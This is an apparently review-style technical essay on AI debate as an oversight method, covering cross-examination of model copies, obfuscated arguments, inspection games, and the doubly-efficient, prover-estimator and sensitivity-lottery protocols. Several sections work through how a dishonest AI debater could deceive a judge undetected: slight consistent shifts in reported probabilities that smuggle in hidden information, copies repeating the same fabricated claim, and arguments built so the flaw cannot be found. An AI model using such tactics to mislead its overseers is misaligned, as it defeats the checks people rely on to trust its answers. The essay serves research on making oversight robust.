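Isolated copies also call for sequential equilibrium rather than subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a copy cannot tell whether Bob has already made his challenge, and so no subgame begins at its answer. But Barnes and colleagues think the game may have no equilibrium at all, because a debater benefits from being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

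They illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two players, all copies of each other. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret, and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Teammates who choose at random will often choose different moves, so a team does better by always playing one move. The other team can then play the move that beats it, which gives the first team a reason to switch, and so on without end.

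This conclusion depends on treating teammates as a single strategy run twice. If they count as separate players, the game has an equilibrium in which all four choose at random. Each team then clashes two-thirds of the time, but no player can do better by changing alone. (This follows from the definition of Nash equilibrium and is not in the original example.) A trained model is closer to a single strategy, because its copies share weights and training changes them all at once. Barnes and colleagues worried that this could make training unstable.

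### Lies that survive questioning

Cross-examination exposes contradictions, so a lie that every copy repeats can survive it. Suppose ten copies of Alice all falsely say that there are six primes between 11 and 20. Bob learns that she is committed to this claim, but it remains unchecked unless the judge counts the primes.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse consistent distortions too small to punish. They use the randomised protocol from the 2023 paper, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation. Bob can stop the debate if a figure looks wrong, and the judge then estimates the probability by sampling. In the least sensitive case they consider, the judge ignores discrepancies below 1/600. If Alice shifts every probability by less than 1/2,400 in the same direction, her chance of winning hardly changes.

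Over many steps, Alice can use these shifts to convey information unrelated to the verdict. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, she could hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. By their formula, a window of 256 steps would catch a constant shift of 1/2,400. Alice would then win at most 1 time in 150, compared with at least 3 in 5 for a debater who is right and doesn't shift its figures. The judge has to sample more, and a shift that kept changing direction could cancel out in the average. The analysis is mathematical and does not test any models.

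Copies can also agree on a falsehood that nobody planned. Suppose Alice, defending her code, says that a colleague reviewed it, and Bob asks who. Alice had no one in mind, but all ten copies may make up the same name because they have the same weights and context. Human suspects in separate rooms would probably give different names. The judge should treat the copies' ten answers as one guess repeated ten times.

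Adding randomness to the answers might break this agreement, but it could also make honest debaters look inconsistent. If an honest copy makes a mistake in 5% of its answers, ten questions will produce at least one mistake about 40% of the time. The rules let Bob show the judge only the mistaken answer.

Other lies survive because nobody asks the right question. Alice might say that her code "passes all the tests" when half of them were skipped and she means only the ones that ran. A copy of Alice might admit this if Bob asked how many tests ran, but if he doesn't think to ask, the admission remains an unreached claim.

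Questioning is also of little use when neither side can locate the flaw. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, suggested that one pipe would squirt farther, and she couldn't find the mistake. A copy of the dishonest debater could have answered questions about each step consistently without revealing it. (An argument that a huge number has no prime factors can hide its error in the same way.)

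### Trials with human debaters

In trials by Barnes and colleagues, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. To make the test harder, they let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

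The researchers' early free-text debates fell short even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. They then introduced structured rounds and cross-examination, testing the changes mostly on themselves. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures for debates with and without it, so the size of the effect is unclear. The reports are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the method.

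Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers needed a substitute. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round in question. The opponent commits to a meaning there, and the debate continues from that point. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

Another version, which they had not tested, uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner answers the same question, having seen the debate only up to the original claim. Alice's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. A reader of the post by Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team should use this challenge whenever its chance of winning otherwise is below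 one half. Another reader suggested asking yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win if the two answers differ, but noticed that she could then ask something so obscure that even honest teammates might disagree.

These substitutes are unnecessary with language models, which are easy to copy. A good experiment would still need to separate the effect of isolation from the effect of asking more questions. One group of judges could see answers from copies that had read the transcript only up to the point before the challenge, and another could see answers to the same questions from debaters that had read the whole transcript. If both groups were equally accurate, isolation would not have improved the judges' accuracy.

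## Checking a single step: penalties, costs and hidden errors

If every copy of Alice repeats the same lie, questioning more copies won't expose it, and someone has to test the lie itself. The judge can run only a few tests, so it matters a great deal who picks the step to test. The judge can pick one at random, Bob can point to one, or the two debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step.

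### Random checks and the size of the penalty

Suppose Alice's argument has T steps, exactly one of them is a lie, and the judge tests one step at random. The chance p of catching the lie is then 1/T. Let G be what Alice gains if the lie goes unnoticed and L what she loses if the judge catches it, both compared with telling the truth. On average, lying earns her (1 − p)G − pL, so she has no reason to lie if

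pL ≥ (1 − p)G.

With p = 1/T, this becomes L ≥ (T − 1)G. For an argument of a million steps, the loss must be at least 999,999 times the gain. If the loss can be no larger than the gain, p must be at least one half, which means testing at least half a million steps.

A penalty a million times the gain would also hit honest debaters. One who gets a single step wrong by accident runs the same risk as the liar, and so loses about G on average. A debater in training might never encounter the penalty at all. If 100,000 debates each contain one such lie, the chance that the judge catches even one of them is about 10%. (Economic mechanisms such as Moore–Repullo's use large fines too, but there a fine follows a challenge and not a random draw.)

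Random checks work better if the judge more often tests the steps that most affect the answer, or if a liar has to falsify many steps to change the answer.

### Letting the opponent find the step

If Bob can point to the false step, one test raises the chance of catching the lie to 1. Any loss then makes lying worse than telling the truth.

Bob doesn't need to recognize the error if he has run the same computation as Alice. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client with little computing power that hands a computation to several servers it doesn't trust. Their protocols guarantee the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

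*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes its method for settling a dispute between two servers that start from the same state but report different results. A referee asks each server for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement must have arisen in the second half, otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step remains, then runs that step to see which server was right. If a dishonest server departs from the correct computation at step 700,001 of a million and never returns to it, the servers agree at step 500,000 and disagree at step 750,000, so the referee looks between those two points next. The search takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The servers send only a hash of each state, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge, so the referee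 never has to read the states in full.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half contained Alice's false figure, whereas here comparing two fingerprints is enough. This works only if both parties can repeat the computation exactly. Two language models working on the same legal question would rarely go through the same intermediate steps, so the referee would have nothing to compare at the halfway point. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that refereed protocols are simpler and much more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted server, but that they don't seem to apply directly to testing black-box objects such as machine-learning models.

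### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives Bob a definite computation to search for errors. It is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing and the judge needs far less. The computation can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, some requiring human judgement, such as "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws".

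In the simplest version, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Bob carries them out too and names one step he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them, asking a human at most one question.

An honest debater can win this debate even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However misleading a dishonest Alice makes her transcript, if it ends in a wrong answer, at least one written step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all. If the transcript is correct, any step Bob names will pass the test. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is little more than the work of doing the task once.

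Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that works by halving, like the prime-counting debate. Alice gives the state of the computation at each midpoint, so she no longer has to show every step. But for a computation of a million steps, the judge has to check about 20 complete states, and each state may be long.

Disagreement between people complicates the use of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

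The guarantee that the debater who is right wins at least three times in five holds only if the final answer is not too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" may change by at most Kδ for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the computation. It can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgements when K is 1. (The authors chose these constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.)

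The larger drawback of this approach is how much writing it requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their prover-estimator paper that, for the pull request discussed earlier, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was originally meant to settle arguments far too long for anyone to write out, by exploring only one branch of them.

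### Errors that neither debater can find

To explore just one branch, Bob has to know which one to take, and sometimes he can't know. In the standard example, the number x is the product of two large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. (RSA encryption relies on this.) Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor of x. When Bob picks an interval, she divides it into smaller ones and says the same about each.

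Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that a factor exists and that one of Alice's claims is false. But Bob would have to factor x to pick the right interval every time. AI safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument, because Alice has broken an easy question into sub-questions so hard that neither debater can find the flaw.

Suppose a debate has six levels, each claim splits into ten sub-claims, and a single claim at the bottom is false. If Bob can only guess, he picks the right branch one time in ten at each level and reaches the flaw once in a million debates. Letting him choose is then no better than testing a random step, and the loss would again have to be about a million times the gain. The odds are far worse in the real example, where the number has 2,048 bits and splitting the candidates ten ways at a time takes more than 300 levels to reach single numbers.

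Alice doesn't know which of her statements is false either. She knows her conclusion is wrong, but each interval she names probably contains no factor. She and every isolated copy of her can therefore sincerely say that each sub-claim is probably true.

The judge can't accept Bob's word that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any correct argument. With prime numbers, the judge can easily check Bob's claim by running the Miller–Rabin test. Checking is harder when the reason for doubt is as general as Barnes's in the debate about the two water pipes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments, which suggests to them that debates may tend towards it in some settings.

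The proof that perfect debaters reach the right verdict still holds, because a Bob who could factor x would win. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem for debaters with realistic limits by making Alice write out her whole argument. In the tree with a million claims at the bottom, Bob can check them all. With a 2,048-bit number, Alice would need more than 10³⁰⁰ lines to rule out every possible factor, so she could never finish.

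### When checking doesn't pay

Bob may also not look for a lie even when he could find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting Alice's output after training as long as Bob doesn't object, but his silence means little if he hasn't checked.

Suppose checking costs Bob c, and catching a lie pays him R. The cost might come from a penalty on long answers, or from a limited computing budget that he could spend on something else. R includes any loss that he avoids by not letting the lie through. In each cell of the table, Alice's payoff comes first:

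| | Bob checks | Bob doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lies | −L, R − c | G, 0 |
| Alice tells the truth | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. As long as R is larger than c, neither player can settle on a fixed choice. If Alice never lied, Bob would save c by not checking, and then she would do better to lie. If she always lied, he would always check, and she would do better to tell the truth.

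In equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent. If Alice lies with probability q, checking earns Bob qR − c on average, which is zero when q = c/R. If Bob checks with probability s, lying earns Alice (1 − s)G − sL on average, which is zero when s = G/(G + L). At this value of s, the earlier deterrence condition holds with equality.

With c = 1, R = 20, G = 1 and L = 9, Alice lies 5% of the time and Bob checks 10% of the time. In 4.5% of debates, Alice lies and Bob doesn't check.

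A harsher penalty slightly increases the share of debates with an undetected lie. If L rises from 9 to 99, Bob checks only 1% of the time. Alice still lies 5% of the time because her rate depends only on Bob's cost and reward, so the share rises to 4.95%. Raising Bob's reward to 100 works much better, since it cuts the rate of lying to 1%.

If Bob could commit to checking slightly more than 10% of arguments, Alice would stop lying altogether. But his checks would then never catch anything, so without some outside commitment he would have good reason to stop spending resources on them.

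Blockchain engineers have the same problem with optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain and then post the results to it. Validators can challenge a result by submitting a fraud proof, and they lose a deposit if the challenge is mistaken. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the verifier's dilemma. If the results are always right, validators never earn a reward, so they have no incentive to check.

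One remedy is to plant errors. In the example above, Bob profits from checking if more than 5% of arguments contain a planted error, even if Alice never lies. At 6%, checking every argument earns him an average of 0.06 × 20 − 1 = 0.2 per argument. He would then catch any lie Alice told, so she would have no reason to tell one. Someone has to pay Bob's rewards, which average 1.2 per argument, and remove the planted errors he misses. The planted errors must also resemble Alice's real lies, or Bob will learn to look only for the planted kind.

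In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes a test for rollup validators that needs no planted errors. Whoever processes the transactions posts a hash of the resulting state. Occasionally, a randomly chosen validator must supply the two hashes that combine to produce the posted one, and pays a fine if it can't do so in time. A validator that has computed the state already knows them, though a lazy one might still get them from someone else.

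If the system runs a test in a fraction *a* of rounds, chooses among *N* validators and imposes a fine *F*, staying attentive is worthwhile as long as it costs at most *aF/N* per round. Lee puts the cost of running a validator at a deliberately high $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute round. With ten validators and a fine of about $500, running a test in 0.28% of rounds is enough, so each validator faces one roughly every 75 days.

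The fine gives validators a reason to pay attention even when nobody cheats. Lee also considers a cheater who can block tests in any round with a false result. This doesn't help the cheater, because the tests in honest rounds keep the validators watching.

A judge could test Bob in a similar way by asking for an intermediate result that Alice hasn't shown. But Lee's analysis assumes that a validator who is paying attention always detects fraud. With an obfuscated argument, Bob could pass every such test without knowing where the flaw is.

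### Replacing the opponent with random checks

An opponent who can't find the flaw, or doesn't look for it, adds little to a random check. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use protocols with no opponent, in which a single AI system, the prover, has to convince the judge. They doubt that one can count on two AI systems to have equal abilities and the right incentives, and on at least one of them to be truthful.

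No such protocol can work for every computation that relies on human answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the answers change.

The prover carries out the whole computation and records each question and the answer a human would give. It sends the judge a hash of the record, so it can't change any entry later. It then uses a cryptographic protocol to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks a human each of those questions. The prover therefore commits to its answers before it knows which ones the judge will test, as an isolated copy does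 under cross-examination.

If ε is 1%, the judge needs 200 checks, however long the computation is. To get a wrong result accepted, the prover has to falsify more than 1% of the answers, and the chance that 200 random checks miss all of them is below 14%. By the deterrence formula, a loss of about one-sixth of the gain is then enough to make cheating unprofitable. (This assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and may need more checks.)

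The protocol protects the result, not the individual answers. If 1,000 answers out of a million are false, 200 random checks miss all of them about 82% of the time. The false answers can't change the result, but they remain in the record as unchecked claims.

Robustness also excludes arguments like Alice's about the composite number, where a single false claim changes the answer. With a million claims, ε would have to be below one in a million, so 2/ε would be more than two million checks, which is more than it would take to check every claim.

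Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes, but a liar can concentrate on one question. Suppose the result depends on each of a million questions, and the prover records answers from 11 people for each. Falsifying six answers to one question, out of 11 million answers in total, is enough to change the result. Tasks are more naturally robust when many judgements bear on the same conclusion. If 600 out of 1,000 judgements favour one side and the majority decides, a liar has to change at least 100 of them to remove that majority, and about 20 random checks would probably expose this. Chen and colleagues leave open how far redundancy can make ordinary tasks robust.

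They also show that one check can be enough without any robustness, if a low-degree polynomial can describe the source of the answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A prover who falsifies even one answer therefore has to commit to a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, and a check at a random point almost certainly reveals the error. One can convert a database into this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same with human judgement.

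Either way, the judge needs a description of the computation the prover is supposed to carry out. Such a description is easy to write for the prime-counting debate, but for many tasks people would like to give AI systems, nobody knows how. Chen and colleagues leave those tasks to future work, and they have not yet tried their protocols on real models.

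## Protocols that choose which claim is tested

Two recent protocols don't need a description of the whole computation in advance, because Alice splits claims as she goes and the debate follows only one branch. Bob still has a role in both, but he doesn't have to find a false claim. In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice chooses which estimate to contest. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters to Alice's conclusion.

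### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, opens with a yes-or-no answer. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random source then draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Every later round has the same steps:

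1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. It may depend on how the earlier ones turn out, so he can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
3. The random source draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim from Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
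4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, times the weight of the round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she earns.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, the judge's check replaces the draw.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of five published studies support it. In fact, all five do. Bob gives her claim a 20% probability, and she says this is too low. If Bob then gives each study 90%, independently of the others, the draws will favour her claim about 99% of the time, and she earns about 0.79 times the weight of the round. To avoid this, Bob has to give the studies low probabilities too. Alice then contests one of them, and he has the same problem one level down. Eventually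 he either gives probabilities that conflict with his earlier ones, which rewards Alice, or carries his error down to a claim that the judge can test.

For the last test, the protocol queries Alice for the evidence behind the final claim, with the rest of the debate removed from her context. Like an isolated copy under cross-examination, she doesn't know how the debate reached that claim. All the evidence she might give at the bottom of the tree therefore has to belong to one fixed proof, which she can't adapt to the path that Bob's estimates led her to take.

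The weights grow by a factor ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three splits, they are:

| Stage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/256 |
| First split | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/16 |
| Third split | 1/4 |
| Judge's check | 1 |

### How sturdy an argument has to be

Alice can rely on these rewards only if her argument tolerates small errors. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares sub-claims to pieces of evidence. If Bob gives each piece a 90% probability, he should give the main claim a probability of, say, 95%.

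Suppose Bob's overall probability for every sub-claim is within e of the truth, counting a true sub-claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Under the corrected definition, the decomposition is ρ-stable if the combined verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρe, however Bob's errors are related to each other. A lower ρ means the argument is more robust to these errors.

An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10. If all ten are true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 90% probability, which is ten points too low, but the verdict is wrong every time. A majority vote among 99 papers that all support a claim is much less sensitive to small errors. Bob could say there is a 20% chance that 50 papers, chosen at random, fail to support the claim. Each paper's probability is again about ten points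 too low, but the verdict is wrong only 20% of the time, so ρ is about 2.

The 2025 version measured errors in Bob's conditional probabilities instead, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed it. An example (not theirs) shows how far apart the two measures can be. Bob says that all 99 papers fail together with probability 10% and otherwise all hold. Each paper's overall probability is ten points off. But once the first paper has failed, he gives the second a 0% chance of holding, which is as wrong as a probability can be. A condition that covers only small conditional errors therefore doesn't apply to this Bob. Yet under the 2025 rules, Alice could contest his worst probabilities only if the debate reached them, which happened only when the draw made the first paper fail, one time in ten.

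### Why Bob cannot gain by doubting a sturdy argument

Suppose Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and each of her splits is 4-stable. She answers truthfully, always names the direction of Bob's error correctly, and contests the sub-claim where his overall probability is furthest off. If Bob is honest too, she earns 1/256 from the opening draw and nothing afterwards.

Could Bob push her below that by lying? Let e be the error in his opening probability, and let a, b and c be his largest errors in the three splits. Compared with being honest, the most he can expect to gain at each stage is:

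| Stage | Bob's gain from lying |
|---|---|
| Opening draw | e/256 |
| First split | (4a − e)/64 |
| Second split | (4b − a)/16 |
| Third split | (4c − b)/4 |
| Judge's check | −c |

Each split penalizes Bob for the error already in his claim. He can gain up to four times the new error, because the split is 4-stable, but the next round penalizes him for that error at four times the weight. Everything cancels except e/256 − e/64 = −3e/256. Lying about the main claim therefore lowers Bob's expected payoff, and Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/256 whatever he does. This is the protocol's completeness guarantee, and it holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

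A correct argument can fail if it is not stable. Suppose Alice says that a number is prime, and her only argument is that none of ten intervals contains a factor, each of which she splits into ten smaller intervals, and so on. She is right, but Bob gives her claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one interval contains a factor. He gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor, each smaller interval 99%, and each interval at the next level 99.9%. His probabilities are consistent with each other at every stage, so Alice expects to earn nothing until the judge's check, which earns her 0.001. That is about a quarter of the 1/256 she would earn with a stable argument. She would do better against this Bob by saying that the number is composite, because she would then earn 1/256 from the opening draw for agreeing with him.

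### Bob's defence against hidden flaws

Bob needs to be able to do this because he can't tell a delicate true argument from an obfuscated one. If the number is composite, one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor, but neither debater knows which. For each interval, Bob gives a 90% probability that it contains no factor. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing by disputing Bob's well-calibrated estimate.

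The soundness theorem extends this to other dishonest arguments. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs somewhat more computing than she does and who holds her average payoff to at most

P/256 + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. The leftover η can be as small as one likes, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. The guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer on a particular one. It doesn't require her argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety.

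The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeated correction. It starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If some test built from Alice's own strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers on average, the procedure adjusts them to defeat that test. It repeats this until no such test remains, which must happen after a limited number of adjustments, so Bob's computation stays manageable. Nobody could carry out the procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find one some other way.

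The computation this Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a split, because he has to represent every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 papers have about 6 × 10²⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each split has a small, fixed number of sub-claims. This restriction is awkward because a natural way to make an argument sturdy is to give it many pieces of evidence.

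Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, protects an honest debater from a far stronger opponent, but prover-estimator debate doesn't protect Bob in this way. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

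### What the equilibrium leaves open

Together, the two guarantees imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where she commits first, provided that sturdy arguments she can follow are almost always available. If she answered a share γ of questions wrongly, some strategy for Bob would limit her payoff to about (1 − γ)/256, whereas committing to honesty would give her about 1/256.

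The margins are thin. To keep wrong answers below 5%, the proof needs each debater to be within about 1/25,600 of the best payoff available to it. Exceptions also have to be very rare. On a question where Alice's honest strategy breaks down, she could lose up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, which is 340 times what she normally earns. (If she recognises such a question, she can call Bob's probabilities about right and lose nothing.)

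Alice has to be the one who commits because Bob tailors his defence to her strategy. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply. They also note that developers can detect failed training by monitoring her average payoff, which should fall below a known threshold if she can't find sturdy arguments that she understands.

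Bob's individual probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose three studies all support a claim and two would be enough. Bob correctly gives the claim 100%, then gives the studies 100%, 100% and 0%. Every draw still favours the claim, so his answers pass the consistency check. Bob is penalised for the error in the next round only if Alice contests the third study. If she contests the first instead, the false 0% stays in the transcript unchecked.

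If Alice always contested the largest error, she would discourage this, because any error might be the one she picks. But equilibrium doesn't require her to do that. She has to contest errors that would overturn a correct answer, since Bob could otherwise exploit her, but ignoring a harmless error like this one doesn't reduce her payoff. The Bob in the soundness proof is well calibrated on average, but only as measured by tests built from Alice's strategy, and another Bob might do just as well against her with worse probabilities. The protocol therefore guarantees only that uncontested estimates are somewhat consistent as a group. Combined, they should roughly reproduce the probability Bob gave for the claim above them, since Alice could otherwise gain from the difference.

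### How common are sturdy arguments?

Barnes, who had identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, called the technical work impressive but doubted that it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that she had always seen the problem as one of recognising good arguments. A protocol can be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted one that could identify when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one, and could then accept even a long and delicate argument.

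She also thought the 2025 stability condition was strong. As she read it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims, which excluded any proof where every step has to be right. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor ρ at each level, but this helps little with long proofs. If Alice keeps halving a proof of a million steps, each split has a ρ of 2 and the debate has 20 levels. Alice's guaranteed reward is then 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth of the weight of the judge's check.

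Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, under the earlier definition, that a sturdy version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim at the bottom. They left open how often people can find such evidence and whether a judge can tell that it is independent. Alice also has to know the answers to the sub-claims. Irving pointed out that one can always add redundancy to a problem by rewriting it algebraically, but the rewritten problem may consist of claims that Alice doesn't know how to answer.

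Another reader, Charlie Steiner, worried about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. Bob might be unable to both match the judge and keep his probabilities consistent, and Alice chooses the sub-claims. Irving agreed that bias is a big issue. A biased judge could reach the wrong answer even after checking the entire argument, so a protocol that only speeds up the checking doesn't fix the bias, though he thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of it.

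### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play Alice and Bob, with larger commercial models as the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends.

Neither improved reliably in up to 100 iterations. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob answered close to 50% at every level even though he had the passage.

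Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. The experiment is too limited to show that. By their own account, the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they did not test for obfuscated arguments. They also trained Bob on the judge's labels instead of the protocol's rewards. The results show that the protocol needs an Alice who can already write relevant sub-claims, since this one did not learn to from the rewards.

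### Choosing the claim by lottery

The second protocol handles the same kinds of problems without probability estimates. Alice answers the main question, splits it into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. She loses immediately if her answer doesn't follow from her marks. Bob then measures how easily a few wrong marks could change her answer, and Alice also loses immediately if this sensitivity exceeds a limit agreed in advance. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with Alice defending her mark for it. At the end, the judge checks the last sub-claim.

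The measure is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose marks, if all reversed, would reverse Alice's conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition, and it equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. Bob finds weights with this smallest total and draws each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

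*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates this with 99 published papers, where a claim counts as true if a majority of them support it. Suppose Alice marks 66 papers as supporting. To overturn her majority, at least 17 of these marks have to be wrong, since that would leave 49. The best weights are therefore 1/17 for each of the 66 papers and zero for the other 33, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation works for other lists:

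| Papers marked as supporting | Wrong marks needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, correcting all of her wrong marks would reverse it, so those marks form a sensitive block. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob draws one of her wrong marks with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice starts the next round defending another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge's check exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

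Bob doesn't have to know which marks are wrong. With a limit of 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each run, so 293 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If every split has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a sensitivity of 10, which is over the limit, so it loses before the lottery starts, whether it is obfuscated or correct.

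No method of choosing which claims to test can do much better on such a tree. Suppose the tree has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the questions at the bottom are all different, and the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Then keeping the error rate to at most ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 1%, that is 63 questions. However a checker spreads m questions over the tree, some set of bottom claims would reverse the conclusion, yet the checker looks at that set with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If the false claims are there, the checker will probably see exactly what it would see in an honest debate.

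This holds even if the checker can read the whole tree and talk to Alice, and it explains why repeatedly halving a million-step proof doesn't help. The halving creates 20 levels, and with a sensitivity of 2 at each level, reliable checking still takes about a million questions. A protocol that asks fewer questions would need a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, or some knowledge of how human judgements are related.

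### Is honesty really the dominant strategy?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* claims that following its protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The proof for Alice assumes that at every step she can find an honest decomposition whose sensitivity is within the limit, and that she can answer every sub-claim in it. Under these assumptions, an honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better.

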